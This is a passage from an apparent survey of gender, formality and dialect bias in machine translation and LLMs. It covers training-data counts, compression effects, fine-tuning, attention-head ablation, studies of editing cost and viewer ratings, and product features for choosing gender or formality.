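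Newer models may have been trained on public test sets. WinoMT has been online since 2019, and a model could have learned to handle its sentence patterns without learning to follow pronouns in general. MT-GenEval, mGeNTE and CoCoA-MT also have reference translations that a model could memorise, which WinoMT lacks. Contamination would normally inflate a system's scores, so it casts more doubt on reported progress than on reported errors. The best way to avoid it is to test on new material. For example, GPT-5.2 got nearly every stated gender right in the Chinese challenge set, which appeared only after the researchers had tested the model.

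Finally, scores change with the labelling software, by a few points in the Italian example. The difference between Llama2 and TowerInstruct was much larger, at almost ten points in accuracy and 24 in Minimal Pair Accuracy. The linguist's labels support ranking TowerInstruct higher, since 33% of its job titles were feminine and only 18% of Llama2's, in a sample where half the people were women. A gap of two or three points between systems is too small to trust without a hand-labelled sample. Such a sample matters most in languages like Russian, where the software often finds no gender.

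## Experiments on causes inside the systems

Counting masculine translations shows that a system is skewed but not why. To find a cause, researchers can measure a possible source of the skew, such as the share of women in the training text, or change one part of a system and see whether its translations change. Most of this work concerns gender.

### Men and women in the training text

The usual explanation for the masculine default is that systems learn from text in which men outnumber women. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the imbalance among speakers in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates often used as training data. They matched each sentence with its speaker's gender and found that women had spoken 32% to 33% of the sentences in all ten language pairs they used. This count matters for words that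 speakers use about themselves, such as the French *heureux* or *heureuse* ("happy"), but it doesn't show whether the debates mention more male doctors than female ones.

The researchers then trained two systems for each language pair, one of them with the label "FEMALE" or "MALE" before each English sentence. In French, the label raised the BLEU score from 37.82 to 39.26 overall, and from 37.32 to 38.57 on sentences in which a woman says "I". The labelled system wrote *heureuse* where the plain one had a woman say *je suis heureux*. Missing information therefore causes some of the errors, as it did in the test on TED talks. The other languages gained much less, and Spanish, which marks gender as often as French, gained nothing. BLEU covers the whole sentence, so some of the French gain may come from other word choices.

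Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, searched the training data of three systems for gendered English words such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman". Sentences with masculine words outnumbered those with feminine words by 2.4 to 1 in the German data, 1.8 to 1 in the Hebrew data and 1.1 to 1 in the Spanish data.

The overall ratio is a poor guide to the skew. The Spanish system should have been the most balanced by this measure, but it translated people in WinoMT as men more than six times as often as it translated them as women. Its ΔG, the gap in F1 between men and women, was 36.7 points, compared with 18.6 in German. The Spanish data came from United Nations documents, which contain many phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women" that mention women but not their jobs. A count of *doctora* against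 *doctor* would be more relevant.

*SeamlessM4T* (2023), the paper on a multilingual model for speech and text, reports that masculine words predominate in most of the English datasets its developers checked with a list of 29 words. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) extends such counts to 55 languages and gives an example of another weakness of word lists. The Vietnamese *ba* means both "father" and "three", so the count of masculine words comes out too high. The paper also finds that some human translations into Spanish and Catalan use the masculine where the English leaves gender open. A system can learn this default from the translations, and a count of English words would miss it.

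### What a faster model loses

Companies that run translation services want fast models, and they usually check with BLEU that speed hasn't harmed quality. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether BLEU misses damage to gender. Their test sentences are short and leave no doubt about gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady". They trained English–German and English–Spanish models with and without four common techniques:

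- Greedy search keeps only the best partial translation at each step, where the standard model kept five.
- Average attention gives all the words written so far equal weight, so the model no longer works out which of them matter for the next word.
- A shallow decoder has fewer layers of computation, here two instead of six.
- Quantization stores the network's numbers less precisely, in 8 bits each.

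The table shows BLEU on ordinary text and how often the models used the right gender for women in jobs that men dominate.

| Technique | German BLEU | German, women right | Spanish BLEU | Spanish, women right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 31.6% | 33.2 | 41.7% |
| Greedy search | 26.7 | 29.7% | 32.7 | 42.8% |
| Average attention | 27.1 | 23.9% | 32.9 | 33.6% |
| Shallow decoder | 27.0 | 30.3% | 32.7 | 33.8% |
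| Quantization | 26.1 | 24.6% | 32.7 | 37.2% |
| All four | 24.7 | 14.8% | 31.1 | 29.5% |

All four together cut translation time by about 80%. In German, accuracy fell by 53% for women in these jobs, but only from 74.2% to 70.3% for men in the same jobs. Renduchintala and colleagues emphasise that BLEU fell by only 9%, but men's accuracy is a better comparison because BLEU and accuracy are on different scales.

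Narrowing the search did the least harm, and none in Spanish. This makes sense because a search that keeps five candidates already favours the most likely form. Average attention did much more harm but barely changed BLEU, which fell by 0.1 points in German. The change is small because a wrong article and noun are only two words in a sentence, and ordinary test sets rarely mention women in jobs such as mechanic.

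Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, compressed a much larger NMT model, M2M-100, which has 12 billion parameters. They tested quantization and pruning, which sets the smallest of the network's numbers to zero. They measured the gap on WinoMT as

ψ = (F1<sub>m</sub> − F1<sub>f</sub>) / (F1<sub>m</sub> + F1<sub>f</sub>)

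where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that the model gets no women right. Averaged over ten languages, ψ was 0.174 for the original model, 0.217 with 30% of the numbers removed and 0.290 with 45% removed. Average translation quality fell from 22.4 to 21.0 and 15.1 on spBLEU. Quantization hardly changed either measure (0.182 and 22.3).

Quantization was more harmful in the smaller models, where it also lowered BLEU more, especially in German. The difference may come from model size or the rounding method. Neither paper tests why accuracy falls more for women than for men, but a masculine default would explain it. Damage to the part of a network that connects "lady" with "physician" would push the translation towards the default, which is already correct for men.

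### Retraining on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne tried to remove the skew from finished German, Spanish and Hebrew models by fine-tuning them, or briefly training them further, on 388 sentences. These pair each of 194 professions with both genders, as in "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". Since nothing else changed, any difference in gender accuracy must come from the fine-tuning. The table shows the German results.

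| German model | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.7 | 60.1% | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% | −0.7 |
| Stopped early, no professions from WinoMT | 40.6 | 71.2% | 3.9 |
| Fine-tuned until it stopped improving | 36.5 | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty for change | 42.2 | 74.2% | 2.2 |
| Original translations, gender chosen again | 42.5 | 81.7% | −2.4 |

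With early stopping, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 68.6% in Spanish and from 51.3% to 65.7% in Hebrew. A model that had only learned to use both genders equally often would score about 47%, so the fine-tuned models must have been using the pronouns. They are unlikely to have learned this from the 388 fine-tuning sentences, because those mention one person each and WinoMT sentences mention two. The models could probably already connect pronouns with job titles, and fine-tuning only had to weaken their preference for the masculine.

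Another possibility is that the models simply learned feminine job titles they had rarely seen. To test this, the researchers removed every profession that appears in WinoMT and added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" in their place. The German model still made about 60% of its original gain, so new vocabulary can explain only part of it.

The fine-tuning also made general translation worse, and the loss grew the longer it went on. Saunders and Byrne limited it in two ways. One was to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

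new loss = *L* + λ Σ *F*<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

*L* is the ordinary loss, θ<sub>j</sub> is one of the network's parameters, θ<sub>j</sub><sup>old</sup> is its value before fine-tuning, and *F*<sub>j</sub> is an estimate of how much that parameter matters for general translation. λ controls the strength of the penalty. Changes to important parameters are penalized more, so the model mostly adjusts the others. The penalty limited the drop in translation quality to about half a BLEU point but also reduced the gain in accuracy somewhat.

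The other method kept the original translation and reconsidered only its gender. A program lists the gendered variants of each word, such as *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin*, and the fine-tuned model picks the best combination. General quality barely changes because the model can't alter anything else. The method also worked on the output of commercial services, raising Google Translate's 2019 German accuracy from 59.4% to 80.0% and SYSTRAN's from 48.6% to 78.4%.

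The experiment shows that balanced examples can correct a skew, but not that unbalanced examples caused it. Another comparison in the paper gives better evidence about the cause. Saunders and Byrne took the English training sentences that contain gendered words and fine-tuned the models on them twice, once with the human translations and once with the original model's translations. The English was identical, but ΔG was higher after training on machine output in all three languages: 20.0 against 15.9 in German, 31.6 against 24.3 in Spanish, and 23.0 against 12.2 in Hebrew. A model's translations are therefore more skewed training data than human ones.

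Developers often build a small, fast model by training it on a larger model's translations, a method called distillation. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested this for English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. In Swahili, the large model scored 52.9 on a WinoMT-based measure of gender accuracy. A small model trained on its likeliest translations scored 49.2, and one trained on ten sampled translations of each sentence scored 51.7. This order is what we would expect if training on the likeliest translations amplified gender bias, but all the scores are close to 50, the level of guessing. These three languages don't mark masculine and feminine on job titles, so the translations often contain no gender marking to measure.

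### One shared network or several

The design of a network can also affect gender accuracy when the training data stay the same. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) compared a system that uses a single encoder and decoder for all languages with one that has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. They trained both on the same text in English, German, Spanish and French, and then again with Russian added.

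| Target language | Shared, no Russian | Separate, no Russian | Shared, with Russian | Separate, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.9% | 56.3% | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Spanish | 51.7% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| French | 45.6% | 45.8% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Russian | n/a | n/a | 35.4% | 32.1% |

The separate design had higher WinoMT accuracy everywhere except in Russian, where every system scored poorly. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because adding Russian raised its German accuracy by nine points, although Russian text should be of little help with German job titles. Separate networks also give each language more parameters, so the gain may come from capacity rather than separation. Accuracy improved mostly because the system produced more feminine forms, and in Spanish the stereotype gap (ΔS) grew from 6.8 in the shared design to 21.5 in the separate one.

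Costa-jussà and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in a WinoMT sentence from the encoder's representation of the word "the". That word has no gender, so any information about gender must come from the rest of the sentence. The classifier did better with the separate encoders. This suggests that they carry more information about the pronoun, but the comparison is a correlation and doesn't show that the decoder uses that information.

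### Switching off attention heads

LLMs and most NMT models contain attention heads, small components that determine how much each word draws on the others. When a model writes *la* before *bibliotecaria* ("librarian"), some heads may give a lot of weight to "she" in the English sentence. In 2025, Manna and colleagues found that in three NMT models a few specialised heads attended strongly to "she", while attention to "he" was more spread out. But a head can attend to a word without affecting the output, so attention alone does not establish a cause.

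In 2026, Manna and colleagues therefore switched heads off in the tuned LLMs TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. They proceeded as follows:

1. They kept only WinoMT pairs in which the model had translated both the "he" and the "she" sentence correctly and had given the correct article the higher probability.
2. They ranked all the heads by how much attention they paid to the pronoun while the model wrote the job title and its article. They made one ranking for "he" and another for "she".
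3. They switched off the highest-ranked heads by setting their output to zero, adding one head at a time up to 20.
4. After each removal, they compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as *il* and *la* in Italian.
5. As a control, they repeated the procedure with heads chosen at random.

They left out German because the same German article can be masculine or feminine depending on the grammatical case.

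Removing random heads barely changed the probabilities, but removing the highest-ranked heads had a large effect in "she" sentences. In TowerInstruct, the masculine article became more likely on average than the feminine one after four removals in Italian, five in French and six in Spanish. In "he" sentences, the masculine article remained more likely throughout. The table shows how often the preferred article switched to the wrong gender. For comparison, the last column gives the share of job titles in the "they" sentences that each model made masculine with no heads removed.

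| Model and target language | Heads switched off | "She" sentences that turned masculine | "He" sentences that turned feminine | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% | 76.3% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 5 of 1,024 | 79.1% | 4.3% | 73.3% |
| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 6 of 1,024 | 74.7% | 6.2% | 77.7% |
| GemmaX2, Italian | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% | 78.1% |
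| GemmaX2, French | 17 of 672 | 51.9% | 8.1% | 73.0% |
| GemmaX2, Spanish | 17 of 672 | 51.1% | 5.0% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus, Italian | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% | 89.1% |
| TowerPlus, French | 16 of 672 | 27.8% | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| TowerPlus, Spanish | 15 of 672 | 19.2% | 0.6% | 92.8% |

A masculine default explains the asymmetry. Without the heads that carry information about the pronoun, the model translates the job title much as if the sentence had no gender cue. It then usually writes the masculine, which is right for "he" but wrong for "she". On this account, the model uses the masculine unless a cue in the sentence shifts it to the feminine.

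The last column allows a rough check. If removing the heads erased "she" completely, those sentences should turn masculine about as often as the "they" sentences are masculine. TowerInstruct comes very close. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus fall well short, so information about "she" must also reach the article by other routes in those models. The check is rough because the "they" figures cover all the sentences, while the other figures cover only pairs that the model had solved.

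The same check makes the "he" results harder to explain. TowerInstruct used the feminine for about a quarter of the people called "they", but at most 10% of its "he" sentences turned feminine. Information about "he" may therefore be spread over many heads, as the 2025 study suggests, and remain after a few are removed. Manna and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. The masculine could persist both because it is the default and because the information about "he" is widely spread.

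Stereotypes also influence which gender GemmaX2 uses when heads are switched off. Italian "she" sentences turned masculine 69.8% of the time for male-dominated jobs and 31.3% for female-dominated jobs. "He" sentences turned feminine 15.6% of the time for female-dominated jobs and never for male-dominated jobs. TowerPlus showed almost no such difference in its "she" sentences.

Ranking heads by attention may miss some that matter. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, forced individual heads to attend to a chosen word and measured the change in accuracy. A head's usual level of attention did not reliably predict its effect. Ranking by attention also leaves out heads that pass on information about the pronoun without attending to it directly.

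These are small models, and the three target languages are closely related. Nobody outside the companies can switch off attention heads in GPT-5.2 or Claude, so it is unknown whether the largest models work the same way. The experiment also covers only masculine and feminine forms. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) includes neutral wording in a similar test, but outside translation.

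### Register and dialect

No published experiment appears to trace why a translation system prefers *tu* to *vous*, or a standard variety to a dialect. The nearest work on register is by Maka and colleagues, who included formality among the 50 features they tested in four small open LLMs. The models had to use earlier sentences to choose the right word, for example by keeping the same form of address. Forcing certain attention heads to attend to the relevant word improved several kinds of choice. This shows how a model can use context, but not what it defaults to without it. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this research to Japanese honorifics in small bilingual models, not to defaults in translation.

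For dialect, the closest evidence comes from Arabic LLMs that write text without translating it. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, studied ALLaM and Fanar, two models that tend to answer in Modern Standard Arabic. They collected up to 12,000 sentence pairs per dialect, each with a standard and a dialect version, and recorded the network's internal state *h* for both. The average difference gives a direction from standard to dialect:

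*v* = average of (*h*<sub>dialect</sub> − *h*<sub>standard</sub>)

The researchers added a multiple of *v* to each model's internal state while it generated text. This made the models write dialect even when the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic. Changing only the individual neurons most active for a dialect did not have this effect, although it sometimes strengthened the dialect when the prompt already used it.

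The models can therefore write more dialect than they do by default, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain their use of standard Arabic. ALLaM kept to the dialect after the researchers steered only its first 10 to 20 word fragments, which suggests that it settles on a variety early and continues in it. Fanar needed steering throughout. Strong steering made the Moroccan answers worse, so steering does not always produce good dialect.

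In translation, the evidence on dialect is still correlational. Kantharuban and colleagues, for example, found a link between shared vocabulary and scores. On formality, at least one experiment is comparable to Saunders and Byrne's. Nădejde and colleagues changed their models' form of address by training on 400 labelled sentences per language. This shows that developers can change the default, but it doesn't explain where the default came from. To find out, researchers could switch off the attention heads that attend to a word such as "sir" in the English and see whether the Spanish translation then defaults to *tú* or *usted*.

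## Studies with translators and readers, and changes to translation products

Accuracy scores don't measure how a wrong form affects the person who has to correct it or read it. *What the Harm?*, by Savoldi and colleagues, reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing the problem. In 18 of those, participants only judged translations. Five surveyed users, and one worked with a community on what gender-fair translation should look like.

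### What it costs to correct the gender

The researchers then measured the cost themselves, with 88 participants, 14 of them Italian high-school students and the rest professional translators. Google Translate translated English sentences into Italian, Spanish or German, and the participants corrected the output so that it referred to a woman or to a man, as instructed, fixing only essential mistakes. Two different participants corrected each sentence, one for each gender. Each participant worked on about 30 sentences, half of them feminine, and didn't know the purpose of the study.

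The sentences came from MT-GenEval (Wikipedia) and MuST-SHE (TED talks). The table shows the total editing time for each set and how many of its 250 sentences the participants changed.

| Target language and type of sentence | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English states the gender | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
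| Italian, speaker says "I" | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender open | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender open | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender open, students | 2 h 08 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long as the masculine ones and needed 12.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 4.0. That is about three times as many edits, although the paper's summary says four. The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender. The time gap was largest among the students and in German. The students corrected little except gendered words, so their figures come closest to showing the extra work due to gender alone.

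The time ratio is probably too high. The editing software recorded zero seconds for sentences that needed no change, which leaves out the time spent reading them, and most masculine sentences needed no change. If reading each one took ten seconds, the average would be about 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine ones, a ratio of 1.5. This problem doesn't affect the edit counts.

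Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a translation agency would charge for the Italian sets that professionals edited, which averaged 5,629 words. They assumed a full price of €0.09 per word, of which a customer pays 35% for light corrections (fewer than ten edits per 100 words) and 40% for heavier ones. The feminine text would then cost €202.63 and the masculine text €177.30. The feminine text needed 10.9 edits per 100 words, just over the threshold, so slightly fewer edits would have made the prices equal. If the contract sets a flat rate of 35%, the customer pays €177.30 for either text and the translator isn't paid for the extra work.

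Automatic bias scores correlated only weakly with this effort. The study compared the BLEU gap between the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence with the gaps in edits and in time, and found correlations of −0.19 and −0.18, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Edits and time correlated with each other at 0.54. But BLEU is unreliable for single sentences, and developers normally use it to compare systems on whole texts. The study tested only one system, so it can't show whether a BLEU gap would identify the system that creates the most work for women.

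The task resembles a woman correcting a translation of her own CV. It is less like most other uses of machine translation, because every sentence mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to show, and the participants all knew the correct gender and could read the target language. An email with one gendered word would take seconds to fix. A woman who can't read Italian would fix nothing and might publish a biography that describes her as a man. Editing time doesn't measure that harm, which may well be greater than the effort of correction.

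### Viewers and a non-binary character

Joke Daems, Cynthia Van Hee and Alicia Van Muylem studied viewers instead of editors in a 2026 EAMT workshop paper. In the Netflix series *Sex Education*, the character Cal uses the pronoun "they". Netflix's Dutch subtitles translate it as *hen*, normally the object form "them", or *die*, normally "that one". ModernMT, a commercial system, translated all 19 uses of "they" as a subject with the plural *ze* or *zij* and plural verbs, so the translations referred to several people instead of Cal.

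The researchers subtitled a 90-second clip, in which Cal's mother asks a radio show for advice, in three versions that differed only in their pronouns. Each viewer saw one version. Afterwards, the viewers also rated from 1 to 7 how suitable each pronoun was for non-binary people in general. Of 124 responses, 77 were usable. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's regression.

| Age | *die* | *hen* | *zij* (plural) |
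|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 25–35 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 36 and over | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Across all ages, *zij* scored 1.4 points lower than *die*, and *die* and *hen* did not differ significantly. Viewers over 35 gave all three low ratings and slightly preferred *hen*, but there were only 23 of them.

Attitudes predicted the ratings better than age did. Each extra point of support for gender-inclusive language, measured on a seven-point scale, raised the ratings of the two Dutch pronouns that translators chose, by about 0.6 for *die* and 0.4 for *hen*. It raised the rating of *zij*, the plural that the machine used, by less than 0.1.

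Viewers rated the subtitles' choice of words for Cal on a five-point scale. The averages were 4.4 with *die*, 3.8 with *hen* and 3.6 with *zij*, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the pronoun, which left 46 people: 23 of the 24 who saw *hen*, 13 of the 19 who saw *die* and only 10 of the 17 who saw *zij*. The pronoun may have bothered the excluded viewers least, so the ratings for *die* and *zij* could be too low.

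The researchers recruited participants, most of them young, through their own contacts and social media. These viewers found the plural unsuitable when asked directly, but the study does not show that it spoiled the programme for them. Daems and colleagues also cite an earlier Dutch experiment in which neither *hen* nor *die* made newspaper articles harder to understand, although readers found *hen* awkward as a subject unless the article explained that the person was non-binary.

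### Simulated users and register

French speakers in the DiaBLa conversations and Japanese raters of work emails have also judged register, but those studies did not time corrections or estimate their cost. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), a large recent test, uses language models instead of people. Its 5,624 scenarios come from film subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. An LLM wrote an average of about 16 yes-or-no checks for each scenario, covering meaning, purpose and tone, and social fit, which includes register and honorifics. Another model played the recipient and replied to the message.

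All ten systems did best on meaning and worst on social fit. In one case, Google Translate's Korean translation of an Indonesian remark about not being able to change the past was accurate but too cold for the situation. CometKiwi scored the translation 0.895 out of 1, but it passed only two of 23 checks. On a set of difficult scenarios, LLMs translating into Korean without context passed 32.1% of the checks. A description of the scene raised this to 35.8%, and detailed instructions with notes on both cultures raised it to 52.4%.

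Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checks, judged the translations and was one of the systems tested. The results show which translations break a model's rules of politeness, and a Korean listener might object to more or fewer of them. Having people edit the translations, as in *What the Harm?*, would give more direct evidence, and this method would suit dialects too. Speakers of Xichangana could edit a system's output until they were willing to send it, and the time they took would show whether they were only changing *sw* to *sv* or rewriting whole sentences.

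### Two versions, or a setting

In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both feminine and masculine forms for some translations. It did this for single English words such as "surgeon" translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for Turkish sentences translated into English (Kuczmarski, 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*).

At first, Google generated the feminine and masculine versions separately and showed them only if they differed in nothing but gender. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reports that they often differed in other ways, so the service failed to offer a choice for up to 40% of the eligible texts. Google then changed the method for translation into English. The new system translated once, checked whether the translation had added a gender that the source left open, and if so had a second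 model rewrite the sentence in the other gender. To train the second model, engineers swapped the pronouns in ordinary English sentences and used a language model to decide, for example, whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

Google's rewriting method cut the share of translations with a gender the source doesn't support by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish. Johnson counts a translation as unbiased if the user sees both versions, so the figure doesn't measure which one the user picks. Rewriting is also easier in English than in Spanish, which marks gender on more words. Google added English-to-Spanish sentences in April 2020 and planned to extend the feature to documents. In mid-2026, Google's help page still described the feature as covering single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feature offers only feminine and masculine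 forms.

Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (March 2023) announced a similar feature for English into Spanish, French and Italian. A program first identifies the people whose gender the sentence reveals. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", it treats the lawyer as a woman and the driver's gender as unspecified, so only the driver's gender should vary between translations. The system then rewrites the translation in several ways, keeps the versions with correct grammatical agreement, and picks the one to which the translation model assigns the highest probability. Michal Měchura of the University of Vienna, writing in the EAMT volume, lists Apple among the companies with features for rewriting translations and cites a 2024 paper on generating gender alternatives.

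Translation products usually offer formality as a setting. AWS's *Amazon Translate now supports formality customization* announced one in February 2022 for the same six languages as CoCoA-MT, the paired formality test. By 2026, AWS's *Setting formality in Amazon Translate* listed 11 target languages and regional variants, including Korean and Mexican Spanish. The setting applies to every sentence in the text, so if a girl in a film scene talks to her friend and then to a judge, the formality will be wrong for one of them. If a customer requests formal Polish, which Amazon doesn't support, the service ignores the setting and translates anyway.

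DeepL has a formality setting for ten languages, including Polish, Russian and Vietnamese. For Japanese it offers plain or polite speech. By default, the software estimates the formality of the source text and matches it, but English "you" shows little about formality because it is used in both formal and informal speech. Only DeepL Pro subscribers can override the default.

LLMs have broadened such settings. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) released a version of Azure Translator, its service for developers, with controls for tone (formal, informal or neutral) and gender (male, female or neutral). The controls work only when the developer chooses an LLM, not the standard NMT that Microsoft still offers. In February 2026, Google added a button to its Translate app in the United States and India that lets people ask follow-up questions about a translation. *Get more context and understand translations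 more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) gives the example of asking how people say something in a particular country or dialect. This helps only users who already suspect the dialect is wrong.

### Asking the user

Two translations, one masculine and one feminine, are enough when a sentence mentions one person of unstated gender. A letter that mentions three such people has eight possible versions in Spanish, and 16 if it also addresses someone as "you", which can be formal or informal. Four questions, one about each person's gender and one about formality, would determine which version is right.

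Fairslator, which Měchura started in 2022 as a personal project, can be added to any translation system. It looks for places where the translation specifies a gender or form of address that the source leaves open, prompts the user to choose, and rewrites the translation to match. It handles translation from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. Měchura calls the current version a proof of concept, and the University of Vienna is now supporting a complete open-source rewrite. The new version will check each translation against a catalogue of patterns that commonly signal a choice the source doesn't support, and outside contributors will be able to add languages.

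DeepL launched a commercial equivalent, Clarify, in March 2025 (The Star, *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*, 2025). It asks users about gender, idioms, dates and words with several meanings. Only subscribers can use it, and in May 2026 DeepL's product page, *Clarify*, still offered it only between English and German. DeepL cut the wait for questions from 20 seconds in early prototypes to about two, according to its staff in *How we made Clarify*.

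Asking the user supplies information that the source doesn't contain and that training data can't provide. It also avoids the dispute over whether a fair system should write "she" for half of all doctors or for the real share who are women, because the user knows which doctor the text is about. But both tools start from a finished translation, so anyone who ignores the question keeps the default. If that default is masculine, the extra work that Savoldi and colleagues measured would be reduced to one click, but only people who need the feminine would have to do it.

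Asking the user also does little about errors where the source states the gender, because detecting ambiguity requires the same skill at linking pronouns to people that the translation system lacked. If a system overlooks the "she" in the next clause, it may ask a needless question, which at least lets the user correct it. If it links "she" to the wrong person, nothing prompts it to ask.

Long documents make this harder. If a contract mentions the same lawyer 40 times, the software can avoid repeating a question only if it recognises that all 40 mentions refer to the same person. DeepL's engineers group related questions to limit repetition, and say the number of questions has to balance accuracy against annoyance to users.

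Sometimes nobody can tell a translation system which gender or form of address is right. A company that translates a million product reviews overnight can't question the reviewers, and a person reading a Turkish news story in English doesn't know the gender of a doctor mentioned in it. Showing that reader both versions, or writing "they", works better than asking a question. For automatic translation, the sender can sometimes supply the answers in advance, for example from a staff list that records how each person wants to be addressed. Otherwise the system uses its default.

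People who can't read the target language benefit most from questions in their own language, because they can answer "Is the doctor a man or a woman?" without knowing Spanish. They still have to trust the rewrite, because they wouldn't notice if the software changed the noun and left the adjective masculine. "Formal or informal?" can be harder to answer, because an English speaker writing to a new colleague in Berlin may not know whether the office uses *du* or *Sie*. They can answer "Who are you writing to?", and an LLM can use the reply. For example, a description of the reader kept GPT-4.5 from calling a Japanese supervisor by their first name.
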